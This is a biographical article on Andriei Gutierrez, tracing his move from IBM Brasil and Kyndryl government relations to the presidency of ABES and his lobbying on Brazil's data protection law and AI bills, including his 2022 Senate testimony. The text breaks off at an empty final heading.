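# Andriei Gutierrez: career from IBM Brasil government relations to the presidency of ABES

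## Education and government-relations work at IBM Brasil and Kyndryl

Andriei Gutierrez is a Brazilian political scientist who has represented technology companies before the Brazilian state since 2015, first at IBM Brasil and then at Kyndryl, the infrastructure-services business that IBM spun off. In March 2025 he became president of ABES (Associação Brasileira das Empresas de Software), the Brazilian association of software companies. He appears often in Brazilian technology policy because he held company and association posts at the same time, while Brazil passed its first general data protection law and began to draft a law on artificial intelligence (AI). He spoke at a Senate hearing on AI legislation in May 2022.

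Government relations staff represent a company or association before lawmakers, ministries and regulators. They follow bills, answer public consultations, meet officials and tell their employer how a proposed rule would affect the business. Large companies often work through both their own staff and the associations they belong to. Gutierrez used both channels in his IBM years, when he also led a digital policy working group at Brasscom, an association of information and communication technology companies. BNamericas' *IBM*, a news report on a press conference that the company gave after he had left, describes IBM Brasil discussing AI rules with the authorities both directly and through Brasscom. IBM Brasil's security leader, Fábio Mucci, said that the company wanted the authorities to separate AI for business from AI for the world in general.

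### The laws and bills

The LGPD (Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados), Law 13.709 of 14 August 2018, is Brazil's general data protection law. It sets rules for how companies and public bodies collect, store, use and transfer personal data, and it has been in force since 2020. The ANPD (Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados) enforces it. According to Demarest's *Atuação da ANPD* (2024), a provisional measure created the ANPD in 2018, a law confirmed it in 2019, and another law made it a public body with its own legal personality in October 2022. President Jair Bolsonaro did not nominate its first five directors until 15 October 2020, according to the National Law Review, and the Senate still had to approve them. Companies therefore had to prepare for the law for about two years without a working regulator to interpret it. The ANPD has since changed "authority" to "agency" in its name, as the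 heading of its *Voto nº 3/2026/GABDIR1/CD* (2026) shows.

The first relevant AI bill, PL 21/2020 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill), consisted mainly of principles. The Chamber of Deputies passed it and sent it to the Senate, which in 2022 set up a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for the pending AI bills. The jurists' draft became PL 2338/2023, which the website LGPD Brasil attributes to Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate. This bill sorts uses of AI by risk. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, and a special committee of the Chamber was working on it in September 2025, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), the shorthand record of a hearing.

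### A doctorate on engineers and their organisations

Gutierrez's biographies list two doctorates, one in political science from the State University of Campinas (Unicamp) and another in sociology from the Université de Provence in France. Both are based on a single thesis, which he defended on 25 February 2011 under a *cotutelle*, an arrangement in which two universities jointly supervise one doctorate. His supervisors were Armando Boito Jr. at Unicamp and Paul Bouffartigue at a French research centre on the economics and sociology of labour. The thesis is in Portuguese, with a long summary in French.

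Gutierrez (2011), in *Ingénieur, politique et société dans le contexte de la restructuration capitaliste brésilienne*, studied how the engineering profession in Brazil changed after 1990, when governments opened the country to foreign trade, privatised state companies and loosened the rules on labour and finance. In his account, the reforms enlarged the private sector and made Brazil more dependent on foreign capital and technology. Brazilian companies shifted from designing products towards engineering production processes, while foreign companies took over more of the research and development. These changes affected engineers' work, and cuts in labour protection and public pensions pushed them to look after their careers and welfare individually.

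The second half of the argument concerns how engineers' organisations behaved politically once the reforms began. Salaried engineers, especially those in the public sector, had led a revival of the profession's unions in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Gutierrez compared the organisations in which employees had the most influence with those in which employers did. He concluded that the large social conflicts of the period strongly shaped the political positions of each part of the profession and each organisation.

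For his thesis, Gutierrez read the official documents and press of two national union federations, of the council that regulates the profession, and of the Instituto de Engenharia de São Paulo, an old association whose active members included many engineering employers. He also interviewed people who had led these bodies in the 1990s. Between April and June 2009 he ran a 100-question online survey, which just over 400 engineers answered, and he then interviewed engineers at Petrobras, the state oil company, and at CPqD, formerly the research centre of the state telephone system. Unions and professional associations helped to circulate the survey, so their members were probably over-represented. Gutierrez acknowledged a different weakness, that a thesis in two disciplines risked going less deep in each.

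While working on his thesis, Gutierrez wrote conference papers on related themes: *Middle class and Brazilian State in the Nineties* (2008), for a workshop on political economy in Procida, Italy; *Engineers and Capitalism in Brazil* (2009), given in Warwick; and *Engineers & Brazilian Capitalist Development* (2010), for the world congress of sociology in Gothenburg.

The thesis is connected with Gutierrez's later career by its subject, how organised interests take positions and press them on the state, although none of its four chapters is about data protection or AI. He studied such organisations from outside for some years and then went to work in them. The change in his standpoint is clearest on foreign technology. In 2011, as a scholar, he described Brazil's reliance on it as one part of a new economic dependence. ABES (2025), announcing his election as president, quoted him as promising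 a policy that would value national technology while keeping a business environment that "does not discriminate or impose barriers to foreign technology". The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a country can build up its own industry and still admit foreign suppliers, but their emphasis is very different. His published biographies give his degrees but not the subject of his thesis, and they do not explain how he moved from one position to the other.

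### IBM Brasil, 2015 to 2021

*Biografia*, published on the ANPD's website among the CVs of candidates for the authority's advisory council, gives the fullest account of Gutierrez's posts at IBM Brasil and Kyndryl. It reads like a candidate's presentation of himself, so its praise carries less weight. ABES gives the same dates, which lends them some support, but it may well have taken them from Gutierrez, who is its own officer.

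Gutierrez worked at IBM Brasil from 2015 to August 2021, first as manager and then as director of government relations and regulatory affairs. *Biografia* and the ABES notices don't give the date of his promotion or name an employer for the four years between his thesis defence and IBM. They mention about twenty years' experience in business and research, which must include his time as a student. *Biografia* also calls him one of IBM's main interlocutors on privacy, data protection and the regulation of AI, which is hard for anyone outside the company to check. These subjects plausibly filled much of his work, because the LGPD was passed, the ANPD created and PL 21/2020 introduced during his six years there.

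IBM's aims for the new rules are easier to document from its other executives' words than from those of Gutierrez. In October 2019, fourteen months after the LGPD became law, IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, spoke at ABES's software conference about what Brazil could learn from Europe. Her slides, *LGPD* (Montgomery, 2019), set out three principles: AI exists to augment human intelligence, data and the insights drawn from it belong to their creator, and AI systems must be transparent and explainable. The slides also showed how IBM divided responsibility for data among its offices and committees. In effect, she was making a case to Brazilian software companies for good internal governance, with IBM as the model. Gutierrez worked for IBM at the time and coordinated ABES's regulatory committee, but the principles are IBM's and cannot be taken as his own views.

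IBM, which Gutierrez represented, was subject to the LGPD and also earned money by helping other companies comply with it. In a brochure offering this help, IBM told Brazilian businesses that the law was in line with international rules such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, and that the two laws were producing innovation and competitive advantages for companies. A supplier in IBM's position has good reason to want a clear data protection law close to the European one, and much less reason to want no law.

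### Kyndryl, from September 2021

Gutierrez left IBM in August 2021 and joined Kyndryl the next month as head of government relations and public policy for Latin America. Kyndryl runs computing infrastructure for other organisations. It deals little with consumers, but it likely handles personal data on its clients' behalf, which makes it subject to data protection rules.

According to a June 2023 ABES notice, Gutierrez was promoted in April of that year to Kyndryl's global lead for public policy on AI. His earlier titles had covered the whole range of regulation, but only in Brazil or Latin America. PL 2338/2023 reached the Senate the same year.

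It is less clear when he left Kyndryl. The June 2023 notice describes his regional post in the present tense, while the March 2025 announcement says he "was the leader" of the Latin American department, so he gave up that post at some point in those 21 months. The later announcement does not mention the global AI role or a new employer. The only current position it gives him is the presidency of ABES.

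### Books and teaching

While at IBM, Gutierrez also published on the laws he dealt with at work. *Biografia* lists five books, all of them collaborations:

| Year | Title | Subject | Role | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Comentários ao GDPR* | European data protection law | Co-author | Thomson Reuters |
| 2019 | *LGPD Comentada* | Brazilian data protection law | Co-author | Thomson Reuters |
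| 2019 | *Inteligência Artificial e Direito* | AI and law | Co-author | Thomson Reuters |
| 2020 | *LGPD Aplicada* | Brazilian data protection law in practice | Co-author | Gen/Atlas |
| 2021 | *Inteligência Artificial: Sociedade, Economia e Estado* | AI, society, the economy and the state | Co-editor | Thomson Reuters |

The list does not show which parts he wrote, so it is better evidence of his subjects than of his opinions. The subjects followed the legislation closely. The book on the GDPR appeared the year that regulation took effect and Brazil adopted its own law, and two of the next three books dealt with the Brazilian law. He was an editor of only the last book, a volume on AI, and so helped choose its contents.

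Gutierrez also began teaching in 2018, always as a guest. He taught on courses for data protection officers, who oversee how organisations handle personal data, at FIA Business School and Opice Blum Academy. He also taught on postgraduate courses in digital law and information technology. *Biografia* lists seven institutions for these, including Mackenzie in São Paulo, the Rio de Janeiro branch of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV-Rio), and the Pontifical Catholic University in the same city. While an executive at IBM and later Kyndryl, he was teaching people who were learning to apply the LGPD inside companies, at a time when the regulator had issued little or no guidance of its own.

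### The candidacy for the data protection council

*Biografia* is on a government website because of the CNPD (Conselho Nacional de Proteção de Dados Pessoais e da Privacidade), the council that advises the ANPD. The council proposes guidelines for a national data protection policy, suggests actions to the ANPD, and organises studies and public debates. It cannot make rules or impose penalties. Of its 23 seats, 13 go to people from outside government, including two for business associations concerned with data processing.

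Nairane Farias Rabelo Leitão, the ANPD director who reported to the authority's board on the 2023 selection, summarised the rules in *Voto nº 18/2023/DIR/NR/ANPD* (Leitão, 2023). Individuals did not apply themselves. An association nominated them and submitted their qualifications and proof of their link to it. The board weighed experience in data protection, how representative the candidate and the association were, and diversity of race, gender and region. It then drew up a shortlist of three for each seat, from which the president of the republic would choose. The ANPD received 72 candidacies, 15 of them from people seeking a second term.

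These rules explain much of the tone and contents of *Biografia*, which had to prove experience and representativeness and devotes most of its length to books, courses and association offices. It also seems to have been slightly out of date when the board considered it. It mentions an office that Gutierrez took up in May 2022, but not the global AI role of April 2023 or the vice-presidency of ABES. The association's council appointed him vice-president on 16 June 2023, a month before nominations closed.

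When the ANPD was forming the first council, ABES (2021) publicly backed eight nominees for seats from a business coalition on the LGPD. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced his choices for the second council on 25 June 2024, almost eleven months after the ANPD had sent him the shortlists. Gutierrez did not get a seat, and the CNPD's *Relatório de Atividades 2024-2025* (2025) does not list him among the members or alternates. The business associations' representatives it lists come from industry federations, direct marketing, banking and card payments, and a group of bodies that includes the digital-economy association camara-e.net.

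## Offices in industry associations and the data protection debate

Gutierrez made most of his recorded statements on data protection on behalf of trade associations in which he held office.

### How a company's lobbyist comes to speak for a sector

Trade associations draw much of their expertise from their members. Companies with government relations departments lend staff to an association's committees, where they follow bills and draft a common position with staff from other companies. Legislators planning a hearing then invite the association because one speaker can represent many companies. The association may send someone from the committee that drafted the position, who speaks on the association's behalf while still employed by a member company.

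According to the Senate's shorthand record, Paulo Milliet Roque, then president of ABES, told a Senate committee on 23 June 2022 that ABES had run a working group on the LGPD since 2018. He said its member companies met every month, kept in touch through chat groups and prepared suggestions for the government. Brasscom's chief executive, Sergio Paulo Gallindo, testified in April 2019 on the measure that created the ANPD. *Lei de Proteção de Dados Pessoais e ANPD* (Gallindo, 2019) begins with Brasscom's membership of 68 business groups before turning to the law.

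Gutierrez's company and association roles overlapped at a conference in May 2018. ABES, IBM and Opice Blum held it at IBM's headquarters in São Paulo, a few days before the GDPR took effect. ABES's *Privacy Summit Brazil discussed the impacts of the GDPR* lists Gutierrez, then an IBM employee, as coordinator of the ABES regulatory committee. An IBM security executive sat on his panel, and Fabio Rua, who directed IBM's government relations in Latin America, spoke for the company on the next one.

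Gutierrez said at the conference that ABES was concerned about legal and regulatory certainty, and that Brazil needed "a national pact for privacy". He added that the GDPR would affect organisations handling Europeans' data in every sector, not only technology companies. In these remarks he did not endorse any particular content for a Brazilian law. Rua was more direct, saying that two bills were stuck in Congress and that legislators should advance the better text. The LGPD became law three months later.

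### Offices from 2015 to 2025

*Biografia* and the notices of ABES and the LGPD Business Forum give the following offices:

| From | Body | Office |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 (to 2021) | Brasscom | Leader of the working group on digital policy and innovation |
| 2016 | ABES | Coordinator of the regulatory committee; co-founder and coordinator of the movement Brasil, País Digital |
| 2020 | LGPD Business Forum | Co-founder and first executive secretary |
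| 2022 | ABES | Deputy director; elected member of the council |
| May 2022 | FecomercioSP | President of the digital economy and innovation council |
| June 2023 | ABES | Vice-president |
| By February 2024 | LGPD Business Forum | Deputy executive secretary |
| March 2025 | ABES | President |

Gutierrez's Brasscom post began in the year he joined IBM and ended in the year he left, which suggests that he held it as IBM's representative. He continued to hold office at ABES after he changed employers. ABES leads Brasil, País Digital ("Brazil, digital country"), a campaign for a "more digital and less unequal" nation. By 2022, Roque was using that phrase as ABES's own slogan.

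FecomercioSP, the federation of commerce, services and tourism in the state of São Paulo, says its council studies the digital economy and proposes public policy. Startup Olé's *Vitor Magnani* (2022) names Magnani, a government relations specialist who also headed an association of digital platforms, as the council's president, so Gutierrez probably succeeded someone with a similar career. Gutierrez still held the post in February 2025, when ABES listed him on an event programme as president of the council and vice-president of ABES.

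The sources disagree about when he first won an elected office in ABES. *Biografia* calls him "elected councillor, director and coordinator of the Regulatory Committee" since 2016. ABES dates only his involvement and committee work to 2016. It says the board invited him to become deputy director in 2022, and that he received the most votes of any candidate for the council that year. ABES's version is more convincing because its pages from 2018 and 2020 introduce him only as the committee's coordinator. *Biografia* probably gave all three offices the date of the earliest.

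The council of ABES unanimously approved his nomination as vice-president in June 2023. ABES's notice omits the year, but it mentions April 2023, and ABES (2024) was already calling him vice-president the following February. He succeeded Rua, a former colleague from IBM's government relations department who had moved to General Motors.

Gutierrez was elected president on 24 March 2025 for a three-year term, after nine years of committee work and a board appointment. He had the support of the people who already ran ABES. His predecessor, Roque, became president of the association's council. According to ABES, the new board consisted of software and technology executives with long ties to the association, some of them former presidents.

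### Whom ABES represents

ABES said in 2025 that it represented about 2,000 companies, which earned some 80% of the revenue of Brazil's software and services sector. It said these companies provided more than 260,000 direct jobs and had about R$103 billion in revenue in 2024. In June 2022, Roque also put the number of companies at 2,000, but gave their share of software revenue as 85% and their jobs as 210,000. The 2025 figures give an average of about 130 employees per company, which may not be typical because a few very large companies could account for most of the jobs.

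ABES's members range from multinationals to small Brazilian firms. Rua and Gutierrez brought IBM and Kyndryl into its leadership. Much of the association's work on the LGPD was for companies without a legal department. It wrote a code of conduct for small businesses that process data, ran courses, and worked with Ernst & Young to build a free, anonymous questionnaire that companies could use to check how far they complied with the law. Roque said that more than 2,000 companies had used the questionnaire.

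These members don't always want the same thing. A small Brazilian developer might welcome protection from the foreign suppliers in the same association. But both benefit from rules that are predictable and cheap to follow, which may be why ABES and Gutierrez mentioned "legal certainty" so often when they discussed data protection.

### The LGPD Business Forum

The Forum began in August 2020 as a campaign called the LGPD Front. ABES's *LGPD Forum* lists three demands from the business bodies: that the government set up the ANPD, that Congress vote on a provisional measure postponing the LGPD's entry into force, and that Congress vote on a constitutional amendment giving the federal government sole power to legislate on data protection. The government set up the ANPD, but the business bodies did not get the postponement. Congress adopted the amendment in 2022.

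Brasscom had already campaigned for the amendment while Gutierrez led its digital policy group, though how far he shaped its position is unknown. Brasscom's *Vote SIM à PEC 17/19!* (2019) argued that the amendment would make states and municipalities follow the LGPD. The amendment also made data protection a fundamental right. ABES's summary of the campaign omits this, but *LGPD faz três anos e debate sobre privacidade e proteção de dados*, by the digital-rights advocates Rielli and Bioni, mentions it first. The amendment could therefore win support from companies that wanted one set of rules and from advocates who wanted a stronger right.

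Gutierrez moderated two of the Front's four online debates in September and October 2020. Senators Eduardo Gomes and Izalci Lucas spoke at one of the two. In June 2022 Gomes requested the hearing at which Roque described ABES's working group, and Izalci chaired it. Gutierrez spoke there for the Forum and thanked Izalci for putting its name forward. Such contacts help explain how a coalition with no legal personality came to testify in the Senate.

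The Forum's size depends on who is counted. Its *Agenda Prioritária* (2023) claims more than 100 entities. At the June 2022 hearing, Roque put the number at more than 70, while Gutierrez, later that morning, counted about 50 members and a wider group of 100 bodies that took part or helped form its positions. The list of signatories to the 2024 agenda has only 19 entries. They include health insurers, retailers, credit bureaus, private universities and machinery makers, but not Brasscom, which Gutierrez had named as a member two years earlier.

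ABES and FecomercioSP ran the Forum's secretariat in 2024. FecomercioSP's data protection consultant, Rony Vainzof, was executive secretary, and the other three officers, including Gutierrez, came from ABES. Gutierrez was also president of FecomercioSP's digital council, so he held senior posts in both associations.

### What Gutierrez told the Senate in June 2022

The hearing of 23 June 2022 concerned a proposed national data protection day. Four of the 11 guests represented business: ABES, Brasscom, the Forum and Magnani's platform association. ABES led the Forum and Brasscom belonged to it, so both associations were in effect represented twice. The guest list included no consumer organisation. A month earlier, Gutierrez had testified on AI for camara-e.net, another association.

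Gutierrez spoke last and asked for a stronger ANPD. He called its work heroic and pointed out that it had little more than 50 employees to oversee every sector of the economy, while Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, had more than a thousand. He welcomed the provisional measure that made the ANPD independent and asked Congress to give the agency a proper budget. He said the LGPD was perhaps not the best text in the world and could be improved, but that it served everyone.

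He also asked for what he called responsive regulation, in which the authority adjusts its measures to the risk and to how the company behaves. Article 50 of the LGPD lets companies and their associations write rules of good practice, which the ANPD can recognise. Gutierrez listed bodies that had published such guides or were preparing them, in fields including health care and precision farming, and asked for the article to have a larger role.

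The Forum's *Manifesto do Setor Empresarial* (2021) gives a commercial reason for companies to lobby for a stronger regulator: the European Commission was unlikely to recognise Brazil's data protection as adequate without an independent authority, and recognition would let personal data move freely between Brazil and the European Union. Companies were also waiting for rules. In August 2023 the ANPD's president, Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior, told the Senate that the authority was finishing about one inspection a month and one regulation every two or three months, and that this was too slow.

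### The 2024 priority agenda

Gutierrez was one of four officers named at the end of the Forum's *Agenda Prioritária do Fórum* (2024), which they launched in Brasília on 20 February with the ANPD's acting head present. This joint text reflects what the coalition agreed on and may not match his view on every point. It is far more specific than anything he said in his own name in 2018 or 2022.

The ANPD had put off work on a national data protection policy until the president appointed new members to the CNPD, the council for which Gutierrez was a candidate. The Forum asked for the appointments to be made and for work on the policy to start immediately. It also wanted the ANPD to finish its pending rules, including those on international data transfers, security incident reporting and data protection officers.

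The Forum objected to the ANPD releasing technical notes and the names of companies under investigation before reaching a final decision, arguing that this could irreparably damage companies that might never be penalised. It proposed that the ANPD publish statistics instead. This would protect companies wrongly under suspicion, but people whose data a company was mishandling might not learn of it until the case had closed. The proposal and the Forum's call for minimal intervention, which it based on the ANPD's own inspection rules, suggest that the coalition wanted the authority to have more capacity for guidance and rule-making than for punishment.

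The Forum opposed presumed moral damages, a doctrine under which a person whose data a company has misused need not prove any harm. It feared a large number of repetitive claims and wanted people to approach the company before suing. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor who coordinates a study of LGPD rulings, told the Senate in August 2023 that courts had issued about 600 decisions applying the law in its first year and would reach between 5,000 and 6,000 in its third. At the same session, the federal judge Caroline Tauk took the growth as a sign that people were becoming aware of their rights. The figures are consistent with both the Forum's concern and Tauk's interpretation, since they do not show how many of the claims had merit.

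The agenda also opposed any requirement to keep data in Brazil and called on the government to lower the cost of computing for local companies developing AI. The first position benefited foreign suppliers, and the second benefited Brazilian developers. Gutierrez promised a similar combination a year later as president of ABES.

In its 2025 agenda, the Forum again called for the ANPD to recruit permanent staff. Commenting on the agenda, Gutierrez said that regulatory complexities "not only generate additional costs, but also represent significant obstacles to innovation", according to ABES.

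### Replies from outside business

Gutierrez did not speak at the Senate's session of 16 August 2023 on five years of the LGPD, and none of its seven guests represented a technology trade association. According to the shorthand record, no speaker answered the Forum directly, but several disagreed with positions that the Forum or the earlier Front had taken. In 2020, when companies were struggling with the pandemic, Congress had let the law take effect but postponed its penalties. Estela Aranha of the Ministry of Justice called this decision, which went against the Front, a very sound choice. Patricia Peck Pinheiro, a lawyer and CNPD member, cited a survey in which 80% of companies did not yet comply, and said that Brazil needed to inspect and fine as well as educate.

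Bruno Bioni, founding director of Data Privacy Brasil, gave the digital-rights groups' reply. Data Privacy Brasil's *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) describes the organisation as a school combined with a civil association that promotes data protection and digital rights. Bioni agreed with the Forum that the ANPD needed a larger budget and its own career staff. He wanted the ANPD to use these resources partly against public bodies, because poor people have to hand over their data to receive benefits.

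Bioni and the Forum disagreed about AI. The Forum maintained in its 2024 agenda that existing laws, including the LGPD, should cover most of the questions AI raised, and that the long-term risks of a premature law far outweighed any short-term benefit. Six months earlier, Bioni had argued that Brazil needed an AI law alongside the LGPD, because decisions that affect people, and even elections, also depend on non-personal data. The LGPD does not cover such data, so his argument counts against relying on it. His argument is weaker against the Forum's warning about haste, and he accepted that the subject called for prudence as well as urgency.

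## Testimony to the Senate's jurists' commission in May 2022

On 13 May 2022, about six weeks before he asked the Senate for a stronger ANPD, Gutierrez told its commission of jurists how he thought Brazil should supervise AI. He worked for Kyndryl at the time but spoke for camara-e.net. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, responsible for summing up the evidence. Gutierrez's panel, the eleventh of twelve, dealt with how to enforce an AI law and whether AI needed its own regulator.

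The Senado Federal's transcript, *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), contains speeches by six guests, questions from seven jurists and a round of short replies. According to the Senado Federal's programme, *Audiências Públicas*, ABES and Brasscom had sent other people to earlier panels. Rony Vainzof of FecomercioSP was the other business speaker on Gutierrez's panel.

Gutierrez said "we" when he argued that Brazil needed an AI law. He presented his praise for the Chamber of Deputies' work on AI and his ideas about the powers of a coordinating committee as personal views. Elsewhere in the testimony, his own opinion is hard to separate from the association's.

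### A technology, not a fundamental right

Gutierrez began by saying that privacy is a fundamental right while AI is a technology, so the approach that had worked well for data protection might not be the best one for an AI law. He pointed out that AI would often be one layer of a production system. An oil company could use it to prospect in deep water, and a farm could use it to decide whether to pick or discard a tomato. Neither use has to involve personal data, but an AI law would cover both.

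The examples make a good case against simply copying the LGPD, but they are less helpful for deciding how far an AI law should protect rights, because sorting tomatoes is unlikely to affect anyone's rights. Vainzof also called AI a tool rather than a right, but he described a recruitment system that penalised women because it had learned from ten years of mostly male CVs, and a passport system in New Zealand that rejected photographs of some people of Asian descent because it wrongly classified their eyes as closed. Rafael Zanatta, a director of Data Privacy Brasil's research association, wanted the law to include a commitment to reducing discrimination, with affected groups taking part in tests and independent experts reviewing the systems.

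Vainzof suggested the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, as a better model than the LGPD. Fabrício da Mota Alves, one of the jurists moderating the panel, disagreed. He admired the Marco Civil but considered its penalties defective, because it did not say which body should apply them and the courts had taken on the job. Even if Gutierrez was right about the LGPD, an AI law would still have to specify who would enforce it.

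### The case for a law and for PL 21/2020

Gutierrez thought Brazil needed an AI bill to give legal certainty to citizens, the state and companies. He expected AI to matter for the country's productivity and public services. Earlier that morning, Gisela Sampaio, a lawyer on the civil liability panel, had doubted whether Brazil needed a bill and said she would wait for the discussion in Europe to develop.

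This position is hard to reconcile with the LGPD Business Forum's 2024 warning against a premature AI law, though less so if he had a light law in mind, as his choice of starting point suggests. He said PL 21/2020 was already a good model, though there was much to improve, and he particularly liked its reliance on existing regulators. García and Venturini (2024) report in *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial* that the bill had just ten articles and that the Chamber passed it under an urgency procedure after only three public hearings.

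Raquel Lima Saraiva, of the Recife research institute IP.rec, said the bill had no penalties or measurable duties, so a supervisory body would have nothing to supervise. She considered its definition of AI too vague for regulation because it depended on a system's ability to "perceive" and "interpret" its surroundings. She also asked the jurists not to rush as the Chamber had.

Zanatta objected more generally to relying on principles and self-regulation. He cited Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, who had argued that ethical principles alone are less likely to restrain AI developers than doctors, because doctors belong to an established profession with a long history of duties towards patients and AI developers have nothing similar. Zanatta told the jurists not to use PL 21/2020 as a reference at all.

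Gutierrez replied that he was not proposing an "absence of sanctions", and he had already said in his speech that existing authorities had the power to punish. This only partly answers Saraiva, because although regulators can penalise a company whose AI system breaks the rules they already enforce, a bill made up of principles would give them few new ones. Gutierrez most wanted to improve the governance part of PL 21/2020, and he did not list any duties he would add for companies.

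### Existing regulators and a coordinating committee

Gutierrez wanted regulation to be decentralised, sectoral and specialised. His proposal divided the work as follows:

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Congress | Names the kinds of risk in the law, such as risks to life, fundamental rights and the environment |
| Intergovernmental committee of regulators and ministries | Sets the levels of risk and harmonises the regulators' work |
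| Multi-sector council, as part of the committee | Gives companies, civil society and academics a say |
| Sector regulators | Decide how risky each use is and apply the rules |
| ANPD | Keeps its role on automated decisions and bias under the LGPD |

The committee was his main addition to PL 21/2020. Without it, he said, one regulator might set its requirements too high and another too low, and their standards and good practices might be incompatible.

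The first speaker on the panel, Professor Fernando Filgueiras, had already argued for decentralisation. He compared AI to a screwdriver in a car factory and said the state should regulate the car, not the screwdriver. Cade, Brazil's competition authority, would deal with algorithms that helped companies collude on prices, and health authorities with medical systems. Filgueiras was an academic and spoke before Gutierrez, so his support carries more weight than that of Vainzof, another business representative. He supported relying on existing regulators and a coordinating body, but did not discuss whether to classify risks after the law had passed.

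Saraiva also opposed a new authority. She thought the courts could handle breaches of the law and preferred a council with equal representation for government, companies, civil society and academics. Of the six guests, only Paloma Mendes, who represented an association for the public governance of personal data, clearly asked for a new independent regulator. She wanted it to work alongside the existing agencies.

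The jurists were more sceptical. Frederico Quadros asked whether a regulator might put its own sector's aims first, so that a health regulator might allow too much intrusion into privacy for the sake of better medical results. Gutierrez accepted that fragmentation was a real risk and that the private sector had more influence over some regulators than others. He said the committee should therefore include specialists from the Ministry of Justice and consumer protection as well as from the regulators. Such a committee could expose a regulator with unusually weak standards. But in his scheme the sector regulator, the body Quadros was worried about, would still decide how to treat each use.

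Gutierrez cited the oil-drilling accident at Frade and the dam disasters at Mariana and Brumadinho to show why supervision should be specialised. He asked who would be responsible if a similar accident involved an automated system with a layer of AI, and answered that regulators, public prosecutors and other authorities were already in place. These cases do call for people who understand drilling and dams, but they are weak evidence that existing supervision is enough, because they happened in sectors that already had regulators.

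Clara Iglesias Keller raised a problem with the council. She said that councils in Brazilian public administration traditionally advise on policy and do not carry it out. The ANPD's advisory council, the CNPD, works this way. Gutierrez's proposal partly avoids the problem because the council would sit within a committee of public authorities with powers assigned by law. In what he called an extremely personal opinion, he suggested that the committee could define categories of risk and look for common standards for reducing it. It could also build a national database of accents to prevent regional bias, a task he considered too important to leave to individual companies. He speculated that it might even discuss the size of penalties. He did not say whether regulators would have to follow its decisions.

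Bruno Bioni, a commission member and Zanatta's colleague at Data Privacy Brasil, asked whether decentralised regulation was compatible with a new authority. He observed that an authority with a multi-sector council would look much like the LGPD's arrangement. Gutierrez did not directly answer the question about a new authority, but he ended by saying that the private sector itself needed some "centrality" for legal certainty. His design was thus closer to the LGPD's than his opening distinction suggested. The main difference was that no single authority would be in charge.

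Estela Aranha made perhaps the most damaging objection at the end of the session, when the guests had no time left to reply. She said that only ten sectors of the Brazilian economy had regulatory agencies, and that these agencies covered almost no consumer relations outside infrastructure. She had also doubted that sector regulators would have expertise in AI.

Gutierrez's proposal fills part of this gap, because Cade and the ANPD work across sectors. Article 20 of the LGPD lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data, and in some cases the ANPD can audit such processing for discrimination. The ANPD could therefore examine a recruitment system like the one Vainzof described, even though recruitment has no regulator of its own. A household product whose faulty AI uses no personal data would be harder to assign to a regulator. Consumer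 protection bodies might handle it, but they would face the lack of expertise that worried Aranha.

### Ex post risk classification

Gutierrez preferred "ex post" risk-based regulation. Congress would name the kinds of risk, the committee would set the levels, and a regulator would then assign each use a level after considering its context and the measures that reduced the danger. Some guests at the hearings had instead recommended that the law list high-risk uses, like the annex to the European Union's proposed AI Act.

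Gutierrez used "ex post" to mean after Congress has passed the law, so a regulator could still classify a system before anyone used it. Other speakers used the term for compensation after harm has occurred, and Zanatta said that no serious policymaker was relying on that alone. His criticism applies less to Gutierrez's plan, in which regulators could impose duties in advance, than to a law that leaves everything to civil liability.

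Gutierrez illustrated the plan with aircraft. Much of flying has long been automated, he said, and a failure could kill people on board and in the city below, so the risk is very high. Authorities allow the automation but require a pilot and a co-pilot to supervise it in real time. Gutierrez called this an extreme form of risk mitigation that allows the use of a system that might otherwise have to be banned. He concluded that regulators should judge a risk together with the measures available to reduce it.

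The example is a better argument for rules that take safeguards into account than for delaying classification until after the law. Congress could write a similar condition into the law, allowing a high-risk use only if a trained person supervises it. Aviation also has a specialised regulator. Paloma Mendes, taking up Gutierrez's example, said that the civil aviation agency had been redesigning its approach to regulation since 2020 and aimed to finish by 2026. Regulators new to AI would have much less experience.

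Both Gutierrez and Vainzof said most uses of AI carried low or medium risk. Gutierrez inferred that rules meant for extreme cases should not hold back the rest. Neither gave figures, but his argument does not depend on the exact share. A short, well-chosen list of high-risk uses could also avoid holding back ordinary ones.

Danilo Doneda, a jurist on the commission, asked whether the committee might encroach on the powers of Congress and destroy the legal certainty it was supposed to provide. Gutierrez said that the law would have to define the committee's powers. This answers the concern about Congress reasonably well, because Congress would decide what to delegate. The concern about certainty is harder to meet. A company would know from the law that risks to life counted, but it could not be sure how the state would treat its product until both the committee and a regulator had acted. Gutierrez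 had argued for a law because it would bring legal certainty, but his method would delay much of that certainty in exchange for classifications that fitted each use better.

Specialists on the civil liability panel had given some support to waiting. Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor, thought it premature for Brazil to adopt European-style graded risk categories, and Sampaio agreed. Nelson Rosenvald, from an institute for the study of civil liability, proposed a compromise list of high-risk activities, which would give companies an early answer but could change as technology developed. Gutierrez referred to that morning's debate on risk but did not comment on Rosenvald's proposal.

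Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records Laura Schertel Mendes's summary of the hearings five days later. She left open the choice between a central regulator and several existing ones, but said that even a decentralised system would need a way of coordinating them, which the pending bills lacked. Gutierrez had asked for such coordination, but so had Filgueiras and Vainzof. She also found broad agreement across the twelve panels that the law should include concrete rules as well as principles. Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) presents the jurists' draft, which listed prohibited uses in the law itself, contrary to the approach Gutierrez had recommended.

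### Who the commission heard

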